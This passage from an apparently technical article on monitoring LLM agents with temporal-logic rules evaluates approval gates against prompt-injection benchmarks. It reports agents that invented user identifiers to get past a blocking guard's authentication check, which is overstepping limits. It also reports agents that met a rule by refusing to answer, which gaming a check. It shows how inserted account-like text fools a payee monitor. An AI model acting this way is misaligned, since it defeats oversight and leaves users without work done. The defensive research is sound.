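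With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98% but success fell to 68%. The gate applies the same prohibitions to any model, but completing the task still depends on the model's ability. In the healthcare tasks, success with the stronger model fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent because the agent didn't retry after a refusal, although it was free to.

An evaluator should therefore report task completion as well as policy conformance. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with Agent-C followed the policy in every retail run but failed to complete about 47% of the tasks. Blocking may not have caused these failures, since the unguarded agent had even lower utility. But utility excludes tasks that the agent completed by breaking the policy, so we can't tell from these figures how many tasks the unguarded agent completed in total.

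Deadlines and escalation help with runs that are stuck waiting. If the user hasn't answered after 30 minutes, the code around the agent can refer the request to a colleague. The design then assumes only that at least one of the two people will answer. This is more plausible than assuming the user will, but a monitor still can't enforce it.

The code can, however, cancel the task if neither person answers by a second deadline. The requirement then becomes

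G(delete → O approve) ∧ G(ask → F(approve ∨ refuse ∨ cancel)).

The gate enforces the first part by blocking unapproved deletions. A timer enforces the second without assuming anything about the people involved, as long as it keeps running even if the agent stops. If nobody answers, the inactive accounts stay in the database, but the request eventually closes.

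## What has monitoring of language-model agents found?

Most published tests of monitors on LLM agents use rules about the order of actions, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". Such rules flag about seven in ten recorded attacks. They also flag many harmless runs, and the logs contain almost no approvals to check. There is much less evidence about agents that loop, stall or stop too early.

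### Which properties the monitors check

The survey by Dantas and colleagues doesn't give enough information to count how many monitors check safety properties and how many check "eventually" or until. Its classification tables record which stage of the work each study addresses, when the check happens and which kind of formal method it uses, but not the form of the formulas. The survey also blurs the distinction between safety and liveness. Under its definitions, any temporal-logic formula about an agent's actions is a safety property, including F report, which is a liveness property.

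The tables show that 13 of the 38 studies are based on temporal logic. Eight of the 38 check actions while the agent runs. Seven of these are enforcement systems, and three of the seven use temporal logic. In a separate comparison of seven systems, Dantas and colleagues rate five as fully evaluating rules about "temporal sequence". One of the five, Agent-C, has both Before and After rules, so this category mixes safety with liveness.

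Individual studies give examples of both safety and liveness properties, but they are not a representative sample. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested refer only to past events. The rules in AgentLTL also require certain calls to happen.

### Five approval rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues used logs that other researchers had published with their benchmarks, and ran no agents themselves. They translated the tool calls in these logs into events and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic. Each of their five rules has the form G(risky → O approve), where "risky" stands for one class of action, identified by words in the tool's name.

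Their largest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. They took the runs of GPT-4o without any defence. In 1,931 of the 6,680 attacked runs, the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Risky action | Words in the tool's name | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
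| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Moving money | transfer, purchase | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing a device or setting | adjust, install | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | – | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Together the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of the 123 benign runs. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%, because there were so few benign runs.

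At a false alarm rate near 29%, most alarms in ordinary use would be false, because most runs are not attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are successful attacks and the rest are harmless. At the measured rates, the monitor would flag about 70 attacks and 2,900 harmless runs, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

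The rates also depend heavily on the task. In the banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because a banking agent's job is to move money. In the travel tasks, it flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Detection also varied by model, from 48.4% to 91.7% across the 22 models with undefended runs in AgentDojo.

On STAC, the monitor flagged the final harmful action in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, and the result is not a full replication of the AgentDojo result. Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number, which makes a software bug unlikely. This agreement is not evidence that the rules or word lists are right, because all the monitors used the same ones.

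The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which a rule about the order of tool calls can't detect.

### How early the alarms came

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the harm. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recorded when each attack first triggered one:

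| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| Only at that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

The STAC column has 354 chains with an alarm, seven more than the 347 above. The 347 chains are those with an alarm at the final action, so the other seven probably triggered alarms only before it.

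Among AgentDojo attacks with an early alarm, the median lead was one tool call and the longest was 13. But an early alarm may be unrelated to the attack, because an attacked agent is usually also working on its user's task, and the same rules flag legitimate transfers and emails. For example, if the agent pays a real invoice and then pays the attacker, the alarm at the invoice counts as an early warning.

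The 52.4% is how often a gate would have had an earlier opportunity to intervene, not the share of attacks it would have prevented. The replay can't show what would have followed, because the agent in a recorded run continues after the alarm as if nothing had happened. A live agent would receive a refusal, and might then give up, ask the user or try another tool.

### Why the rules reduced to checks on action type

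If a log contains no approvals, G(delete → O approve) reduces to G ¬delete. No AgentDojo run contained an approval, so the five approval rules became bans on five kinds of action, and a plain word filter would have produced the same verdicts. The 70.1% therefore reflects the word lists and provides almost no evidence about temporal logic.

The same is nearly true of STAC, where only 6 of the 483 chains contain an approval that the monitor can recognise from a tool's name. The translated log has 357 steps with a relevant event, and 347 of them trigger an alarm, so the approval condition can have prevented an alarm in at most ten chains. Kekatos and colleagues attribute all 136 unflagged chains to final actions outside the five classes. That can't be quite right, since the chain with confirm_for_deletion, described at the beginning, ends in a deletion and went unflagged because of the approval.

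Better extraction would not recover approvals from AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, which states the task, so the user never answers a proposal. None of the 68 tools provides a way to request approval either. In STAC, users write up to five messages. A strict search of these messages finds permission in 39 chains, but it comes before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

An evaluator who checked the completed AgentDojo runs against ¬delete U approve instead of ¬delete W approve would report a violation in every run, even those without a deletion.

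In an early version of the test, every approval the monitor found in AgentDojo was a false match. The word list for approvals included "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), which also occurs in "invite_user_to_slack". The monitor therefore counted 595 such calls as approvals, and each one turned off the rules for the rest of its run. Correcting the error raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

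Approvals are common in some agent logs. Kekatos and colleagues also searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes any data. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the user gave permission before such a change. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to test whether approval rules detect them. Testing this would require a benchmark with both attacks and users who can approve or refuse changes.

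AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge contain no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. Under one rule, a user's consent to a data export is valid for 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made after 48. This confirms that the monitor handles time limits correctly, but it doesn't show whether real agents break such rules or how often.

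### Checking where a payee came from

AgentDojo's banking logs do contain one useful kind of history, namely the accounts that the user has dealt with before. Kekatos and colleagues used it to replace the rule about approvals for transfers:

G ∀x (transfer(x) → O known(x)).

Here transfer(x) means that the agent sends money to account x, and known(x) means that x appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. An attacker's account number usually appears only in the text of an email, so a transfer to it breaks the rule. Under this rule, unlike the five general ones, the verdict on a call can depend on what came before it.

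| Banking rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Transfer to an unknown account | 70.0% (403 of 576) | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

In tests on office tasks, a similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%, but it also reduced detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

Because 25 benign runs are too few to settle much, the researchers also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The narrower payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, which they report as highly significant. But it flags a subset of what the broader rule flags, so it can never add an alarm. A rule that ignored enough transfers at random would also pass this test. The GPT-4o runs provide better evidence for the payee rule, which removed almost half of the false alarms there and lost only about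 an eighth of the detections.

An attacker who can write into the agent's inbox can get past the rule with text that looks like account data, a weakness these figures don't measure. When the researchers inserted one such line into each of the 403 flagged attack runs, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as known in 94.0% of them. For emails, the figure was 99.0% of 203 runs.

They then required that the account appear in the response to a lookup the agent itself had made. This reduced both figures to 0% without changing detection or false alarms on the original logs. The two versions of the rule give identical results unless someone attacks the monitor, so a benchmark without such attacks can't be used to tell which version is sound. They tested the fix only against inserted lines of this kind, and an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat it.

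### AgentLTL: scoring, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez ran live agents. Their system, AgentLTL, uses one set of rules to score completed runs, block calls during a run, and train a model.

AgentLTL interprets formulas over finite traces, as LTLf does, but it evaluates built-in predicates such as "search was called" on the whole run rather than at each step. Taken literally, this makes G(search → F cite) true for a run that cites first and searches afterwards, because both predicates are true at every step. To express order, an engineer has to use separate predicates such as Before, which compares the first calls of two tools, or write a custom predicate that depends on the step. The benchmark's own rules use the order predicates, so this problem doesn't affect its scores.

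Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If three rules have weights 4, 3 and 1 and a run violates only the second, its score is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

The benchmark consists of 12 procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools only do integer arithmetic and mostly have names like tool_a, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. A program carries out each procedure correctly, and the rules come from this reference run. They cover the choice of branch, the arguments, the order of the calls and the number of calls. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models with 360 runs per model in each of three settings:

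- In the baseline, the agent runs freely and the rules only score the result.
- With block-and-warn, the system refuses a violating call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- With soft-block, the system refuses violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Each cell gives the compliance score, followed by the share of correct final answers.

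| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
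| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

The baseline shows that a model can answer correctly without making its calls in the required order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of these violations are probably harmless. Models sometimes make several calls in parallel where the reference run makes them one after another, and with pure arithmetic tools this needn't change the answer, though order would matter more for tools that delete things.

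Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but also lowered accuracy for five. Average accuracy still rose by about 2 percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez's own accuracy figures contradict their claim that this setting helps most models on both measures. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven models.

Part of the damage may come from the system blocking calls it should allow. By its definition, AgentLTL should refuse a call only if the call completes a bad prefix, and should judge "eventually" requirements only when the run is over. Two groups of rules have no bad prefixes, because later calls can always satisfy them. The first requires the agent to call a tool with certain arguments at some point. The second requires the run to contain certain calls in order, possibly with others in between. Yet the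 system intervened 61,111 times for the first group and 62,811 times for the second. It never intervened for the rules on the order of two calls, which do have bad prefixes. Apparently it compares each call with the expected next step, and so refuses calls after which the agent could still have complied.

Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 short examples. Half of the reward was for the compliance score, a quarter for the correct answer and a quarter for similarity to the reference run. On 39 tasks with procedures left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. The model evidently learned more than fixed sequences of tool names. It is unclear how much the temporal rules contributed to these gains, because the other half of the reward also favoured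 correct runs.

A further experiment tested whether agents could find where a function or class is defined in a code repository. The rule was that an answer could name only files and functions that had appeared in a file the agent had opened. An agent can satisfy this rule by refusing to answer, since a refusal names nothing, just as the database agent can satisfy its prohibition by never acting. With a prompt requiring evidence, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that were correct and satisfied the rule rose from 0% to 3.4%. The share that satisfied it without being correct rose from 1.6% to 9.7%, and most of the additional compliant answers were refusals.

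### Agents that loop, stall or stop early

Language-model agents are well known to repeat steps and get stuck in loops. Elkoussy and Perez describe MAST, a 2025 taxonomy in which Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure from more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) cites step repetition from a recent taxonomy of this kind. TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark for single agents, also reports "dead loops". Cemri and colleagues used a language model as a judge to classify runs on a large scale, and TravelPlanner uses keyword rules, but neither method is a temporal monitor.

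AgentLTL comes closest to a test. Its score for a completed run falls if required calls are missing or if the agent makes too many calls, so it penalises stopping early and looping. But an agent that quits halfway can get the same score as one that calls the wrong tool, so the score doesn't separate these failures from others. Elkoussy and Perez list premature termination and unproductive loops among the problems their benchmark revealed, but measuring how often a monitor detects either would require labelling the runs in which they occurred.

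Elkoussy and Perez's training experiment gives indirect evidence about loops. On the full benchmark, the untrained small model made 50.5 tool calls per task on average and answered 13.4% of the tasks correctly. They report that it kept cycling through the tools without making progress. After training, it made 9.1 calls per task and answered 57.2% correctly. The rules helped to train the model to stop doing this, but no monitor had to recognise a loop as it happened.

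Khan's detectors, which come with machine-checked proofs, address different failures in systems where several agents share data. In one example, an agent reads a travel date and starts to prepare a booking. Another agent then changes the date, and the first agent books the old one. A finite log is enough to show this error and the other three anomalies that the detectors cover. The detectors do not cover two agents waiting for each other forever, and Khan lists liveness as a gap in the proofs about concurrent execution.

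An engineer can turn repetition into a safety property by setting a limit. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows at most two actions on the same device within six hours, and MonPoly flagged the third. A rule against making the same call with the same arguments more than five times would have a similar form. Kekatos and colleagues tested their rule only on a log they had written themselves, so it is unknown how many real loops such a limit would catch, or how often it would interrupt an agent that repeatedly checks whether a long job has finished.

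Monitoring can also cause failures. Dantas and colleagues report that a guard on τ-bench blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked the direct route, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The guard blocked those attempts too, the agents invented new identifiers, and the task never ended properly. These runs would have counted as successes if only blocked actions were measured.

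The survey gives this finding its lowest grade of certainty because it comes from one study with two fairly small open-weight models. The 5% alone also can't show how many tasks failed because of the guard, since weak agents fail many tasks without one. The results of Agent-C, which has the model replace a refused call, mostly conflict with this finding. Comparing the two designs on the same models and tasks would show whether replacing refused calls keeps agents from getting stuck.

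## What happens to a verdict when the monitor's observations are wrong or incomplete?

The database agent asks whether it may delete 212 accounts, and the user replies, "Probably fine, but let me check with my manager first." The user has not approved the deletion. If a language model labels the reply as an approval anyway, the monitor for ¬delete U approve outputs true, and no later event can change that. The verdict is then wrong because of the label, even though the monitor evaluated the formula correctly.

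Monitors that read free text depend on such labels. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions over several turns. Its propositions describe the user's current message, the model's reply and the history so far, such as whether an objective from an earlier turn is still active. TemporalGuard, the system described in *SoK*, also labels messages, and its rules refer to the past.

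### One wrong label

Suppose the monitor for ¬delete U approve is still at "?" when the labeller makes a mistake.

| Mistake | Verdict at that step | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| false approval | true | The monitor never reports a later unapproved deletion. |
| false deletion | false | The alarm stands even if the user approves at the next step. |
| missed approval | ? | If the agent now deletes something, the monitor raises a false alarm. |
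| missed deletion | ? | If the user approves later, the monitor outputs a wrong "true". |

The weak rule ¬delete W approve has the same monitor as ¬delete U approve, so observation errors affect both in the same way. If the monitor records an approval that never happened, and a real one follows before any deletion, its verdict is correct but early.

A false approval also undermines rules written about the past. Under G(delete → O approve), where O means "once", it permits every later deletion in the run. The word "slack" disabled the rules of Kekatos and colleagues in this way. The per-task rule G(delete → (¬task S approve)), where S means "since", confines the error to the current task, but the approval carries over if the labeller misses the start of the next one.

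The monitor can't fix wrong or missing observations itself. An engineer who finds a wrong label has to correct it and rerun the monitor from that step, so the system should keep the original messages even after the monitor reaches a verdict.

### How mistakes add up over a run

Suppose that the agent never deletes anything, and that the labeller reports a deletion at each event with probability ε, independently of the other events. The probability that a monitor for G ¬delete wrongly reports a violation within n events is

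1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 9.5% over 100 events and 63% over 1,000, and a false alarm is almost certain over 10,000. To keep this probability below 5% over 1,000 events, the labeller must falsely report a deletion at most about once in 20,000 events.

A long run makes false alarms more likely, but repeated violations are easier to detect than a single one. If the labeller misses each deletion with probability 10%, again independently, the chance that it misses all of three deletions is only 0.1%.

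With until, the monitor can also become more likely to miss a violation as the run gets longer. Suppose the labeller falsely reports an approval at 0.1% of events and makes no other mistakes. If an agent reads 100 tables and then deletes something without approval, there is a 9.5% chance that the monitor has already output true and so misses the deletion. After 1,000 tables, the chance is 63%.

These figures change if the mistakes depend on one another. Suppose a run of 1,000 events consists of 20 different messages, each repeated 50 times, and the labeller always gives the same text the same label. The labeller then has only 20 independent chances to make a mistake, so the share of clean runs with a false alarm falls from 63% to about 2%. The share could be as low as 0.1%, if every label is wrong in those runs and right in all the others, or as high as 100%, if every run contains exactly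 one mistake. The error rate is 0.1% per event in all these cases, so an evaluator should measure false alarms on whole runs.

An average error rate also doesn't protect against an attacker, because someone who finds a sentence that the labeller mistakes for an approval can use it every time.

### Histories that look alike

Even a perfect labeller is not enough if the propositions omit something the rule depends on. Ferrando states a condition for when a monitor receives enough information. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories that can occur in the deployment, obs(τ) what the monitor receives from τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for τ. The observations are sufficient if

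obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

An exact monitor is possible exactly when all histories that produce the same observations have the same correct verdict. If two such histories have different correct verdicts, any monitor gives both the same verdict and is wrong about at least one. If the condition holds, every observation has a correct verdict, which is the one shared by all histories that could have produced it. The condition doesn't provide a way to build the monitor.

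Suppose that the agent may delete a table only after an approval for that same table:

| History | What the monitor receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves deleting *accounts*; the agent deletes *accounts*. | {approve} {delete} | allowed |
| The user approves deleting *accounts*; the agent deletes *billing*. | {approve} {delete} | violation |

Without the table's name, approval for one deletion also counts as approval for the other. A cautious gate could refuse both deletions, but it would then block an approved one. To tell the histories apart, the engineer has to include the name in each event or run a separate monitor for each table. Neither is necessary if the deletion tool only works on *accounts*, because the second history then can't occur.

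Whether observations are sufficient also depends on which verdicts the monitor must distinguish. Suppose the code around the agent forwards only unapproved deletions to the monitor. The monitor can then tell whether a prefix is bad for ¬delete U approve. But if it has received nothing, the user may or may not have approved, so it can't distinguish "true" from "?".

Dropping events that seem irrelevant can also be a mistake. Ferrando gives the example of a limit that counts observations. If an approval is valid for six observations and the agent reads 20 tables before deleting one, the approval has expired by the time of the deletion. But if the engineer filters out the reads to save time, the monitor receives the deletion immediately after the approval and allows it.

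Ferrando's model has a central log that records events in the order they arrive. When several agents work in parallel, that order may not reflect what each agent knew when it acted. For example, a user might approve deleting a table in a conversation with one agent, and a second agent might delete it before learning of the approval. The log would show the approval before the deletion, even though the second agent could not have known about the approval. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) therefore uses a logic whose conditions depend only on events that have causally reached the agent making the decision.

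Timestamps can also be inexact. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues consider a recorder that captures values but not exactly when they occurred, and they use a third truth value for rules about the past. For example, if an approval and a deletion both happened between 10:00 and 10:01, the record may not show which came first.

### Noise without probabilities

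Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study which verdicts remain correct when the channel between system and monitor is unreliable. Their logic, EDMon, has four basic kinds of noise:

- **Loss** removes a step.
- **Corruption** replaces a step with any other.
- **Stuttering** repeats a step.
- **Reordering** swaps two neighbouring steps.

A wrong label counts as a corruption and a dropped message as a loss. Noise affects only the prefix sent so far. The framework assigns no probabilities, so it treats rare and common mistakes the same way.

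Noise affects whether a monitor can rely on a verdict, but it doesn't change whether a property is a safety property. EDMon can express the usual definitions of safety and liveness, and neither mentions noise. Ferguson and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the received prefix gets that verdict, so does every sent prefix that could have produced the received one. If a verdict is trustworthy under one mistake of a given kind, it is also trustworthy under any number of them.

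The table applies this definition to four rules from the earlier sections and lists the trustworthy verdicts among those that a monitor can output.

| Rule | Loss | Reordering | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬delete | false | false, ? | none |
| F report | true | true, ? | none |
| ¬delete U approve | none | ? | none |
| G(alarm → F alert) | ? | ? | ? |

Losing an event can't create a deletion or a report, so an alarm for G ¬delete remains correct, as does a "true" verdict for F report. But a lost event can make either verdict wrong for ¬delete U approve, because that rule depends on the presence of one event and the absence of another. If the channel loses the approval from {approve}{delete}, the monitor raises a false alarm. If it loses the deletion from {delete}{approve}, the monitor misses a violation. Swapping the two events also exchanges "true" and "false". Stuttering, where the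 same observation is repeated consecutively, changes no verdict for any of these rules.

The verdict on the hospital rule G(alarm → F alert) is always "?", so no kind of noise can change it. More generally, Ferguson and colleagues prove that if corruption never changes a property's verdict, then every prefix has the same verdict, so monitoring the property provides no information.

### Repeated sightings

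Some verdicts become certain again if the number of mistakes is limited. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most l steps are corrupt, a monitor can conclude that an event happened at least k times once it has received the event k + l times. No weaker condition guarantees this conclusion. If at most one label is wrong, two observed deletions therefore prove that G ¬delete is false, and two observed reports prove that F report is true.

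A single possible error in the first step's label can leave the verdict on ¬delete U approve open forever, even if every later label is correct. The rule is satisfied if the true first label was {approve} and broken if it was {delete}. Later observations can't settle which verdict is right, because the first approval or deletion decides the outcome and everything after it is irrelevant.

This is a worst case, and an engineer can usually rule out much of it. If the monitor reads deletions from the database's own log and needs a language model only to interpret user messages, then a deletion before the first message that might be an approval is certainly a violation.

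A second channel that makes different errors can also help. Suppose each step has exactly one event, one channel may swap a single pair of neighbouring steps, and another may corrupt a single step. If both channels output "approve, delete, report", a theorem by Ferguson and colleagues implies that the first two events are correct, so the approval came before the deletion. The third event may still be wrong, because the first channel could have swapped the third and fourth events while the second channel mislabelled the third.

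Waiting for a second recorded deletion before raising an alarm is a poor defence against independent random errors. If the monitor falsely records a deletion at 0.1% of events, this rule reduces the share of 1,000-event runs with no real deletion that trigger a false alarm from 63% to 26%. However, an agent that deletes the billing table once would then raise no alarm.

Checking the same event several times is better. If three labellers make independent mistakes at that rate and the majority decides, about 0.3% of clean runs have a false alarm. But language models may well misread the same sentence in the same way. If all three make the same mistake on just 0.01% of events, about 10% of clean runs have a false alarm.

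### How accurate the labels are

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses language models to label the steps of a run and an LTL monitor to check their order. It reports that the models are very effective at labelling individual propositions. It also reports that small models used for labelling match or exceed frontier models that judge compliance themselves. The paper then tests how well models evaluate seven temporal patterns when the rule is given in informal English, precise English, or precise English with the LTL formula. None of these formats reliably improves accuracy across models and patterns. These results support leaving the temporal reasoning to the monitor.

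A labeller that is accurate on single propositions can still make too many errors over a long run. If it wrongly reports a deletion in 1% of messages, with independent errors, about 40% of clean 50-message conversations get a false alarm. High overall accuracy can also hide important mistakes. If one message in 100 is an approval, a labeller that never reports an approval is 99% accurate, but the monitor treats every deletion as unapproved. Even with a perfect labeller, the monitor does the same if the log contains no approvals, as in AgentDojo. An engineer using TemporalGuard or a similar system therefore needs the rates of false and missed labels for each proposition, measured on the kind of conversation the system will monitor.

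The surest remedy is to avoid free text where a mistake would have serious consequences. A confirmation button can record both the approval and the table it covers. Ferrando warns against treating a model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval, and suggests that a trusted component check the evidence and pass only the result to the monitor.

Where free text is unavoidable, a person can check the labels behind an alarm. *SpecGuard* supports this by reporting which turns and propositions matched a forbidden pattern. Reviewing alarms doesn't reveal messages wrongly labelled as approvals, because those labels prevent the alarm. To find these errors, someone also has to check the messages labelled as approvals.

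A labeller could also answer "unsure", and the monitor could then run as two copies, one for each possible answer. After the user's remark about the manager, one copy would output true and the other would stay at "?". If a clear approval came next, both copies would output true. If the agent tried to delete the accounts before any clear approval, the copies' verdicts would conflict, and the gate could hold the deletion and ask the user for a plain yes or no.
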